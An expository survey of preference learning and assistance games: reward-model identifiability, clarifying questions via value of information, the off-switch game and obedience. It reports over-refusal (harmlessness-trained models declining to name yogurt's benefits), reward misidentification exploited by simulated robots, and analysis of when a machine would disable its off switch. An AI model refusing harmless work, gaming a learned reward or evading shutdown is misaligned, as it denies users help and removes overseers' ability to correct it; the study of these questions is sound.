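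Pooled choices between two responses can't distinguish raters with opposing preferences from raters with no preference. Suppose half the raters have one set of preferences and the other half have exactly the opposite. If the first half choose a response 88% of the time, the second half choose it 12% of the time, and the overall rate is 50%. This holds for every pair of responses, and a population of indifferent raters would produce the same result.

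Choices among three responses can reveal the difference. Suppose that a request could get a short, a medium or a long answer. Half the raters value each step up in length at 2 points and the other half value each step down at 2 points. Under the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

| Raters | Any two answers | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about length | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
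| Half want long, half want short | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The medium answer is nobody's favourite in the second population, so few people choose it when offered all three answers. But when offered only the medium and long answers, people who want brevity mostly choose the medium one and the rest mostly choose the long one, so the two effects cancel.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from economics to show that, with enough variety in the responses, one three-way choice from each rater identifies the whole distribution of preferences. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that raters' preferences do not influence which responses they see. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a different model of choice, in which people's preferences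 for different responses can be correlated. Picking the best of three responses is again enough to identify the correlations, but two-way comparisons can miss them. If all the responses are equally popular on average, every two-way comparison comes out at 50% whatever the correlations are, so the data can't be used to learn, for example, that people who like bullet points also tend to like short answers.

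Two-way choices can also work if each rater makes many of them. But the number each rater must make grows with the number of features in the reward function, and a realistic reward model has a huge number of features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated raters with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. For those two, methods trained on three-way choices predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% for two-way choices. For the third personality, three-way choices did slightly worse, at 63% against 65%. A method given each rater's personality and plenty of data reached 71% to 77%. The practical gain from three-way choices was therefore modest, even though the test was designed around the theory.

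Identifying the groups also does not show which group a new user belongs to. For this situation, Chidambaram and colleagues propose a single policy chosen to minimize the loss of the worst-served group. In their tests, it cut the largest group loss by 17% on one dataset and 46% on another, compared with ordinary DPO.

### Three explanations of an even split

Raters can divide evenly between archiving and deleting without forming two opposed groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would produce this split. In the first, everyone has the same faint inclination and answers at random. In the second, half the raters firmly want archiving and half firmly want deletion. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form offers only two options, so everyone picks one at random.

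A developer would want to respond differently to each of these cases. Random answers are noise that the developer can average out. If people split into two groups with firm preferences, the developer would want an assistant that adapts to its user. If nobody has a preference, the assistant might do better to ask what the user is trying to achieve, or the choice may not matter.

Saravanan and colleagues describe any population by three numbers. The lean $\mu$ runs from −1, if everyone picks deletion, to 1, if everyone picks archiving. The persistent disagreement $\tau$ measures how much raters differ from one another in their stable tendencies. The share $\alpha$ is the proportion of responses with no preference either way. The proportion of votes for archiving is $(1+\mu)/2$, which reveals $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

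$$\alpha\le1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

For an even split, $\mu=0$, and $\tau$ and $\alpha$ can each be anything from 0 to 1 as long as their sum is at most 1. A 70/30 split is nearly as uninformative. It gives $\mu=0.4$, so as many as 60% of the raters may have no preference and choose at random. Half of them would choose archiving, and adding the other 40% of raters, who would all choose it, gives 70%.

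Two changes to the questionnaire recover the missing numbers:

| Raters | One forced choice | Same rater asked twice | Rater may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | 50–50 | Contradict themselves half the time | Nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps | 50–50 | Never contradict themselves | Nobody abstains |
| No preference | 50–50 | Contradict themselves half the time | Everybody abstains |

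Asking the same rater twice separates the two camps from random answers, but people without a preference contradict themselves just as often as people who answer at random. An option to abstain picks out the people without a preference and leaves the two camps looking like noise. To tell all three apart, the developer needs both. The repeated questions also measure $\tau$ directly. If two different raters disagree with probability $D_{\text{diff}}$, and one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer with probability $D_{\text{same}}$, then

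$$\tau=2\,(D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}).$$

Abstention takes far fewer answers to measure. Suppose the developer has one question and wants a 95% guarantee of choosing the right response to the disagreement, and the true values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are at least 0.1 from the cut-offs. The paper's formulas give sufficient sample sizes of about 960 answers with the option to abstain, 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 ordinary comparisons, though these may be much larger than necessary. In the paper's simulations, 512 ordinary comparisons and a few dozen answers of the other kinds were enough to distinguish the three cases reliably, but the cases were well separated.

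The proof generously assumes that raters with no preference pick each option with equal probability, and that remembering a first answer does not influence the second. A rater with no preference who always picks the option on the left, or who remembers a random first answer and repeats it, would appear to have a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, so it is unclear how much these problems matter with real raters, many of whom may have no settled opinion on what they are asked.

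Even with both changes, stable disagreement needs interpretation, because it may come from different values or from two groups of raters who read the instructions differently. Saravanan and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others showing that disagreement in real preference data often comes from underspecified tasks, differences in style, or refusals. A rater who doesn't know whether "clear out" means archive or delete has to guess before choosing the better response, so the uncertainty in the instruction carries over into the assistant's training data.

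### Reward models that fit the same choices

All of these proofs allow unlimited data. Real reward models learn from a limited set of comparisons, which usually covers only some of what an assistant could do. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how misleading a good fit to such data can be. They trained reward models for three simulated robots on more than 52,000 comparisons each, using a known reward function to generate the choices. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

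| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, which is smallest at the mouth. The learned reward depended on how far the spoon was in front of the mouth, a number that keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. The two agreed on almost every example, so the reward model was highly accurate, but the robot learned to move the spoon behind the person's head.

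The problem lay at least partly in the learned reward. The reward model for the reaching task gave 45 points to an arm that spun in circles and 3 to one that worked properly. More comparisons of the same sort would have helped little, since few would have shown a spoon behind a person's head. Tien and colleagues recommend choosing comparisons that distinguish between possible explanations for the preferences.

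Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. For each of three tasks and three network sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting state and the order of its data. They pretrained five networks of each size on general text, then used each as the starting point for five separate training runs on the task. On familiar data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. The largest models judged summaries with a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

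The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 new responses. For both summaries and conversations with an assistant, two models from different rounds of pretraining picked different responses more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been between equally good responses. But models from other rounds of pretraining gave a model's top-scoring response a significantly lower score, so the choice often reflected a quirk of one network. Training a language model on one of the reward models increased the disagreement, because the language model moved towards responses that the comparisons had not covered.

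Averaging over several reward models helped, especially when the models were pretrained separately, but it did not remove errors that all of them shared. For example, systems trained to write accurate summaries made them too short, and systems trained for overall quality made them too long. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that they measure what people want.

Later work has found similar variation. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models learned from the same data and shared part of their training, which should have made them more alike. The variance of their scores for a given response still ranged from 3 to 14. Even a variance of 3 is a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a shift of that size turns an even choice into an 85% preference. The paper attributes the disagreement partly to limited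 data, so more comparisons might reduce it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that reward models trained with five different seeds varied by only about 0.011 in their overall test score but by 0.072 on the part of the test that measures subtle preferences, so an overall score can hide the variation that matters most when two responses are close.

Small changes in wording can also reverse a reward model's ranking. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives examples in which replacing words with synonyms was enough, and others in which the researchers added a warning to the correct answer and a line of praise to the wrong one. They searched for changes that would reverse the ranking, so their examples do not show how often ordinary rewording does so.

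In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), language models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another reward model for harmlessness penalized them. This comparison is less controlled than Eisenstein and colleagues', which varied only the random seeds, and the two reward models may have learned from different choices. Still, it shows that two reward models intended to measure the same quality can disagree about whether an assistant should answer a harmless question.

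## What asking the principal can settle

The feeding robot learned the wrong reward because almost none of its comparisons showed a spoon behind a person's head. Anyone who suspected the problem could have asked raters about that case. A learner that picks its own questions can ask about the cases where its remaining hypotheses disagree, and so learn things that no amount of passive watching would reveal.

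### Ten well-chosen tests

Amin and Singh proved this for an observer who can redesign the environment at will. Their method is a binary search, like guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 by repeatedly asking whether it lies above the middle of the remaining range. Here the number is how much a person values some state of the world, and the person answers each question by making a choice.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a version that is easy to follow with files. Take a test computer that can restore deleted files. Kept files have a reward of 0, and every other reward lies somewhere between −1 and 1. The files start out deleted, and the user can either leave them deleted for good or restore them for good. The experimenter charges a known daily fee for leaving them deleted. For a user who values deletion at 0.6, the first four tests go like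 this:

| Daily fee | What the user does | What deletion must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves them deleted | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | Leaves them deleted | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | Restores them | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Restores them | 0.5 to 0.625 |

Each choice halves the range, which starts 2 wide, so after ten choices it is $2/2^{10}$ wide, or about 0.002. Each further decimal place takes three or four more choices.

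In this theory, a demonstration shows what the user would do from every starting state, so the same ten tests can also measure what archived files are worth, and the number of tests doesn't grow with the number of states. Amin and colleagues proved that an observer who picks the tasks can learn every reward to within $\epsilon$ after a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. By contrast, a thousand days of watching on the computer without a second drive produced only one inequality.

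The fee also gives the observer a unit of measurement. A user with no feelings about the files would restore them at the smallest fee and leave them deleted for the smallest bonus, so the observer could detect even indifference. This works only if the user cares about fees exactly as much as the experimenter assumes. Amin and Singh's original version needs no fees. It finds the user's best and worst states by comparing states in pairs, then offers a choice between a third state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. A user who values kept files at 0, archived files at 1 and deleted files at 0.6 would take certain deletion over a 50% chance of an archive, but not over a 75% chance.

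### When someone else picks the tasks

Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can freely arrange a person's environment. Amin and colleagues therefore also study an assistant that cannot choose its tasks. The assistant proposes what to do in each task. If its proposal falls short of the best possible by more than $\epsilon$, the person demonstrates how to do the task correctly, and the proposal counts as one mistake.

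The assistant keeps track of a region that contains the true reward function and acts on the point at its centre. Every correction shows that the truth lies on one side of a cut through that centre, so the assistant discards the other side. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, which makes the calculation manageable but lets some discarded candidates back in. The region still shrinks each time. With $d$ unknown rewards, the assistant makes at most

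$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, which is of order $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, no matter how many tasks it faces. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is 48 mistakes for two unknown rewards and more than a thousand for ten. An observer who picked the tests would need four demonstrations in either case. The formula gives a ceiling, and an assistant may do far better in practice, but Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to $d$. If the person demonstrates single examples instead of a whole policy, the ceiling rises further, roughly by a factor of $1/\epsilon^2$.

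The theorem limits the number of mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the assistant ever learns the reward function. Suppose the user without a second drive wants the same clear-out every week. The assistant copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and never finds out what the user thinks of archiving. This does no harm until someone plugs in a second drive. The assistant may then delete files that the user wanted archived, and the correction will come after the files are gone. Under the theorem, this counts as one mistake, like any other that exceeds the tolerance.

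Fees alone would not have prevented it. Amin and colleagues show that an experimenter who can change the fees but not the environment can learn nothing about differences that the person's choices don't affect. Without a second drive, no fee will get the user to reveal what an archive is worth.

Most real learners would have a limited set of tests to choose from. Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative test available at each step requires only a logarithmic factor more tests than the best possible plan. The most informative test may be one the person cannot complete. When Villin and colleagues let their learner pick mazes for a simulated agent, it often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The agent's random wandering showed that it valued all the other squares equally.

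### What the proofs assume about the person

Amin and colleagues assume that the person always chooses optimally, wants the same things in every test, and notices when the assistant has got something wrong. If the first assumption fails, binary search cannot correct the error. Suppose the user who values deletion at 0.6 slips in the first test and restores the files. The search then rules out every value above 0 and spends the other nine tests closing in on 0. Even with a 2% chance of a slip in each test, 18% of ten-test searches would contain at least one.

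Repeating each test and taking the majority answer would correct most random slips. Villin and colleagues' method already allows for random choices, and they prove that if the person chooses worse than the method assumes, the error grows only in proportion to how much worse the choices are.

A steady bias is more troublesome because repeating the test reproduces the same error. The earlier user would gain 0.5 from deleting an old installer, but a fear of deleting things subtracts 0.6, so in every test this user will act like someone who values deletion at −0.1. Ten tests will establish that figure to within about 0.002, but it will be 0.6 below the true value. Whether observers choose the tests or watch passively, they can identify the reward only if they already know how the person turns wants into actions.

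### What an answer is worth

An assistant can ask its user a question. Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is how much getting the answer before acting is expected to improve the outcome. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites 1959 work by Schlaifer that measures this value in money, and later work that measures it in utility or as the highest price the decision-maker should pay for the answer.

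Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to assistants built on language models. Let $\theta$ be what the user wants, $a$ an action, $U(\theta,a)$ how well the action serves the user, and $y$ the answer to question $q$. Then

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a)\mid y]\Big]-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a)].$$

The first term is what the assistant can expect to achieve if it hears the answer before acting, and the second is what it can achieve by acting now. The assistant subtracts the user's effort in answering from the difference between the two terms, and asks only if the result is positive.

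Suppose again that 70% of the users who say "clear out my old project files" want them archived and 30% want them deleted. The loss is 10 for deleting files the user wanted archived, 1 for archiving files the user wanted deleted, and 0.2 for making the user answer a question.

| What the assistant does | Loss if the user wants an archive | Loss if the user wants deletion | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
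| Deletes at once | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Archives at once | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Asks, then obeys | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best option is to archive, with an average loss of 0.3. A reliable answer removes that loss, and subtracting the 0.2 lost by asking leaves a net gain of 0.1. Asking would not be worthwhile if nearly everyone wanted an archive, or if a mistaken archive caused a loss of only 0.5.

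A question is useless if no answer would change what the assistant does. Checking whether the disk is nearly full lowers the assistant's average uncertainty, and it helped when both mistakes were equally bad, but it doesn't help with the losses in the table. Even among users with nearly full disks, 45% want an archive, so deleting would lose 4.5 on average and archiving would lose 0.55. The assistant should therefore archive whether or not the disk is nearly full.

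This is why Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object to choosing questions by how much uncertainty they remove. A question can reveal a lot about the user without helping with the task. Dong and colleagues make a similar complaint about assistants that ask until their confidence passes a fixed threshold, since the right threshold depends on what a mistake would cost. They tested language models on a guessing game that awarded 1 point for a correct animal, a version that awarded 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, and two tasks about flights and shopping. Their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A later section describes how Pranav M R and colleagues used the principle to train a model to ask questions.

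The assistant can also learn what the user wants by acting first. If it archives the files, it learns as much from an objection as it would from an answer, and only the 30% of users who wanted deletion have to respond. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct an answer afterwards, their assistant often determined that asking first added nothing. This reasoning supports archiving first, since the assistant can still delete the files later, but it doesn't support deleting first.

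The cost of a question is harder to estimate than the figure of 0.2 suggests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies one person who oversees several agents, so that each question holds up the others. An agent can also look for the answer itself, for example in the user's old emails. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the emails contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% if the first has failed, and the third 10% if both have failed, so eventually the agent does better to ask. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because the user can reply while it carries on. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how the tasks delay one another reduced the total cost by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules. The paper assumes that people's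 answers are correct.

### When some answers are wrong

Suppose that the user gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever thing they want, and that the assistant does as it is told. The average loss is then $0.7\times10e+0.3\times e=7.3e$, so the answer is worth

$$0.3-7.3e.$$

This reaches zero at an error rate of about 4%. Since the question costs 0.2, asking stops paying at about 1.4%.

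An error rate of 4% can cancel almost all the benefit of obeying users' answers, because most users want an archive and they lose the most from a wrong answer. Out of 1,000 users, 288 of the 300 who want deletion will say so, but 28 of the 700 who want an archive will also say "delete". Obeying them all saves 288 points and loses 280. The users also lose 200 points by answering questions.

An assistant that knew the error rate could ignore unreliable answers and archive. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly prove that an assistant never expects to do worse by hearing an answer first, as long as it considers enough possible actions and any penalty for asking is left out. But that expectation depends on the assistant's model of how people answer. If 10% of answers are wrong and the assistant trusts them all, asking raises the average loss by 0.43, even before the penalty for asking is added.

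The wording of the question can help a great deal, because wrongly deleting files does much more harm than wrongly archiving them. If a fraction $a$ of the users who want an archive answer "delete", and a fraction $b$ of those who want deletion answer "archive", the value of the answer becomes $0.3-7a-0.3b$. Suppose the assistant deletes the files only if the user types "delete permanently", and archives them otherwise. Perhaps 10% of the people who want deletion don't bother to type it, but only 0.2% of the others type it by accident. The value is then about 0.26, so asking is still worthwhile even though about 3% of users get the wrong result.

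A second question can also make the first worth asking. At an error rate of 2%, one question alone isn't worth asking, since it brings the average loss to 0.35, including the user's effort. If the assistant asks again whenever the user says "delete", and deletes only after hearing it twice, the average loss falls to 0.28, provided that the two errors are independent. This is better than archiving at once. Dong and colleagues' method wouldn't find this strategy, because it evaluates only one question ahead and so would reject the first. Pranav M R and colleagues make the general point that a question with little value of its own may be worth asking because of the questions it makes possible.

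### An answer is also behaviour

The calculation needs a value for $e$, but it is unclear where the assistant could get one. Typing "delete" is an action, so it also falls under the theorem that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. A user who types "delete" may want the files deleted, may want them archived but habitually say the opposite of what they want, or may not care and type the first word that comes to mind.

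More questions don't help in principle. Asking what two plus two equals would expose someone who lies about everything, but not someone who misreports only their wishes. If every answer were wrong, an answer would again be worth 0.3, because the assistant could do the opposite of what it heard. The problem is therefore that the assistant lacks a way to interpret the answers, not that they lack information.

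Armstrong raises the difficulty in *Normative assumptions*. One could label examples of lies and half-truths and train a system to discount such statements, but the labels are human answers too. If some people make the statements and others label them, the system uses the second group's biases to correct the first's.

The usual reply is to assume that people who answer a simple question about their own wishes are mostly sincere and mostly know what they want. This is a normative assumption, but a modest one, because it covers one narrow kind of behaviour, whereas the assumption that people always act in their own interest covers everything they do. It also doesn't have to hold every time for asking to be worthwhile. If a wrong deletion were no worse than a wrong archive, asking would be worthwhile until 10% of the answers were wrong.

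Asking also reveals what the fee experiment could not. Ten tests of the user who fears deleting things gave a precise but wrong value. If the same user says "I'd like the installers gone, I just never dare to delete anything", an assistant that believes this learns both what the user wants and why the user doesn't act on it. That seems a good enough answer to the objection for everyday requests, although an assistant about to do something permanent has much less room for error.

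Armstrong is more cautious about using answers to define human values in general. A procedure that learned from a huge collection of statements about values would be somewhat useful, but Armstrong expects it to go badly wrong in unusual cases. The essay proposes that people first identify the emotions and personal narratives they consider important, and that the system then use these to interpret answers. Armstrong concedes that this is still a way of asking people.

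One reason to want such a step is that people don't treat every influence on a decision alike. Armstrong imagines buyers who offer less for a product in three situations: after hearing a low random number, after the seller insults them, and after the seller insults them in front of an audience. Nearly everyone would call the first influence a bias, but Armstrong regards the lower offer in the third case as perfectly rational. Similarly, an argument with a client may lead a user to answer "delete everything." Whether that is a wish or a mistake depends on which influences ought to count, and the user's answer doesn't settle this.

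### Sincere answers that mislead

People who are honest and know what they want can still mislead an assistant with their answers. The simplest cause is that they misunderstand the question. Suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I remove these files from your disk?", which is as ambiguous as the original instruction. A user who wants the files moved to an external drive will say yes, because moving them does remove them from the disk.

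Asking "Are you sure?" makes this worse, because a user who misread the question is still sure of the answer. If 2% of users misread the question both times, the average loss is 0.41 for asking twice, 0.35 for asking once and 0.3 for archiving without asking. A second question helps with misunderstandings only if it puts the matter differently, for example by saying that no copy will remain anywhere.

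Users may also understand the question but not foresee the consequences of their answer. Someone who answers "delete them permanently" may have forgotten that the folder contains the only signed copy of a contract, or may never have known that another project reads files from it. They have correctly reported what they want done, given what they believe. Chosen tests have the same problem, since a person can demonstrate the best action only if they know what each action leads to.

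The assistant sometimes knows more than its user because it can look inside the folder, so it can mention the contract before it asks. It can also ask about outcomes ("Will you need the signed contract again?") and work out which action leads to them, which is sensible as long as it predicts consequences better than the user does. If neither of them knows that an auditor will want the files next year, asking about the user's wishes won't reveal it. An assistant that then deletes the files is mistaken about the consequences, but it may still be intent aligned on Christiano's definition.

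The third problem is that the user's real intention may not be among those the assistant considers. Going through every possible intention would take far too long, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a few and weigh each against the conversation. Dong and colleagues also restrict the assistant to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which keeps the number of possible answers manageable. In both systems, an intention missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated value of a question.

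Suppose that one user in twenty wants the files handed over to a colleague who is taking over the project, and that archiving them instead costs this user 4. The rest divide between archiving and deletion as before. The user is busy, and a question costs 0.4. An assistant that has thought only of archiving and deletion values an answer at 0.3 and doesn't ask. An open question such as "What should happen to these files?" would really be worth

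$$0.95\times0.3+0.05\times4=0.485,$$

so the assistant should have asked it. If it had asked "Archive or delete?" instead, this user might have picked whichever seemed closer, and the assistant would have been more confident and no better informed.

An open question at least gives the user a chance to mention the colleague, and Nguyen-Hien et al.'s system can add new possibilities to its list after each message. But when the assistant decides whether to ask, it can consider only the wishes it has already thought of.

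## Assistants that learn their principal's goal while acting

A colleague helping to clear out a shared drive usually starts on the obvious files, watches for objections and asks about the doubtful ones along the way. An assistance game models this kind of collaboration, in which a person and a machine pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows it at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition.

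In each round, the person and the machine both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. A parameter $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, while the machine has only a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible $\theta$. Both players receive the same reward, so together they try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big],$$

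where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $a^R_t$ the machine's. The machine doesn't take over the person's desires. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but the robot shouldn't want coffee.

None of these rules covers asking questions, but an assistant that maximizes the shared reward will ask one if it lowers the expected loss from 0.3 to 0.2, as in the earlier example with the project files. Waiting can be worthwhile for the same reason. If the user is about to open the folder anyway, their actions there may show what they want, and the assistant loses only a few minutes.

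### Why the person teaches

The person also has a reason to behave differently when a machine is learning from them. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes a much larger batch. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples:

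| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. With the robot watching, the person makes one of each instead, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.10. This is the best choice for any $\theta$ between $41/92$ and $51/92$, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas someone working alone would make it only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

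Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it can misread a person who is trying to teach. Teaching can also settle cases that ordinary behaviour leaves open. Suppose one user wants an archive, while another only wants disk space and would be equally happy to archive or delete. An assistant that considers them equally likely sees the files being archived. If the second user picks at random, the chance that this is the first user is

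$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac12}=\frac23.$$

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this ceiling appears whenever every action that is best for one goal is also best for another and the person acts as if alone. But a user who only wants space, and knows that the assistant is learning, can delete the files instead at no loss. If they do, archiving identifies the first user with certainty.

This works only if both players expect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies as if the players could agree on them in advance, which they admit is infeasible. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues instead study players who interact repeatedly, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for that case. They measure success by how far the pair's results fall short of what the best coordinated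 strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved.

### When to let the person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine has a plan worth $U$ to the person, who knows $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person either allow it or switch the machine off. Switching off is worth 0.

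Suppose earlier messages have made an assistant 80% sure that its user wants the project files deleted. Deleting them is worth 4 if the user does want this and −10 if not.

| What the assistant does | User wants them gone (80%) | User wants to keep them (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once | 4 | −10 | 1.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announces the plan and waits | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |

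Waiting is better than the next best option by 2, because it avoids a 20% chance of losing 10. If the person never errs, the gain from waiting is always

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

The two terms are 3.2 and 2 here. The gain can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. This depends on the machine treating the person's decision as evidence about $U$. If presses of the off switch were random, the machine would do better to disable it.

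Now let $p$ be the assistant's confidence that the user wants the files gone, and suppose that the user makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. As long as deleting at once is better than doing nothing, the gain from waiting is

$$10(1-p)(1-e)-4pe.$$

The first part is the harm that correct refusals prevent, and the second is the benefit lost through mistaken refusals.

| Assistant's confidence | User never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 30% of the time | Waiting stops paying at |
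|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.00 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 38% errors |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.38 | 22% errors |
| 99% | 0.10 | −0.31 | −1.12 | 2.5% errors |

An assistant that is completely certain of what its user wants gains nothing by waiting for the user's decision if the user never makes mistakes, and does worse by waiting if the user sometimes does. It can be right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch.

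A less crude model of human error assumes that people err less often when more is at stake. Under its formula, a user might wrongly refuse a helpful deletion 27% of the time but wrongly allow a harmful one only 8% of the time. If the assistant is 80% confident that the deletion is helpful, waiting would still gain about 1.

Designers could make a machine defer more by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but this would also make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the loss of usefulness was greater when the machine had more plans to choose from.

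*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the machine in *The Off-Switch Game* never learns the person's preferences and only lets the person make one decision. The paper rebuilds the game with a machine that does learn them.

### Starting before the goal is clear

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others, argues for merging reward learning and acting, so that one policy can take into account how its actions affect what it will learn. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear out the project files, then goes into a meeting without saying whether to archive or delete them. Either way, the assistant needs a list of the files, which are scattered over the disk. It can make the list now and ask its question when the user returns, whereas a system that had to finish learning before acting would have to wait or guess.

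Shah and co-authors also proved that if the person's way of acting is fixed, finding the best assistant reduces to a planning problem with one agent and some hidden information. This is still hard, and most early work used tiny grids with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in Minecraft, with over $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each mistake.

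An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were usually wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search through possible moves uses those estimates to choose an action. The researchers compared the AssistanceZero assistant with assistants trained by imitation, as language models are in the early stages of training.

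| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the person's next action | 2% | 240 |
| Also trained to imitate a human assistant | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero often began by digging out the foundation, which requires little knowledge of the blueprint. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

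The shared reward also matters for safety. While trying to get the standard method to work, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then gain by keeping the person from building.

A language-model version would treat messages as actions. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one model could play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. Because the judge would know the task, an assistant would have less to gain by fooling the user than it does with ordinary ratings.

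Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant of this kind that needs no training. The reward in their "conversational assistance game" is how well the result fits the user's hidden intention, minus the user's burden of reading, answering and correcting. The assistant decides what to do by simulating how the user might reply. In a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer clarifying questions when set to reason more.

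Other researchers train models to ask clarifying questions. Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with two kinds of simulated user. Patient users answered a fixed number of questions, while impatient ones could run out of time without warning. The researchers expected this impatience to favour asking the most valuable questions first. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains models by having them interact with one another, and lets the user set how much a question should count against the assistant. Language models played the users in Pranav M R and colleagues' training and in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, so both sets of results depend on how closely those models behave like people.

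### When obeying is worse than inferring

A robot that sometimes disobeys its user may serve the user better. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from their orders and acts on those preferences. They prove that, with a correct model of the person, the second robot never does worse on average, and that it does better unless the person always gives the best order. People who give worse orders eventually benefit more from the second robot, although it takes longer to learn what they want.

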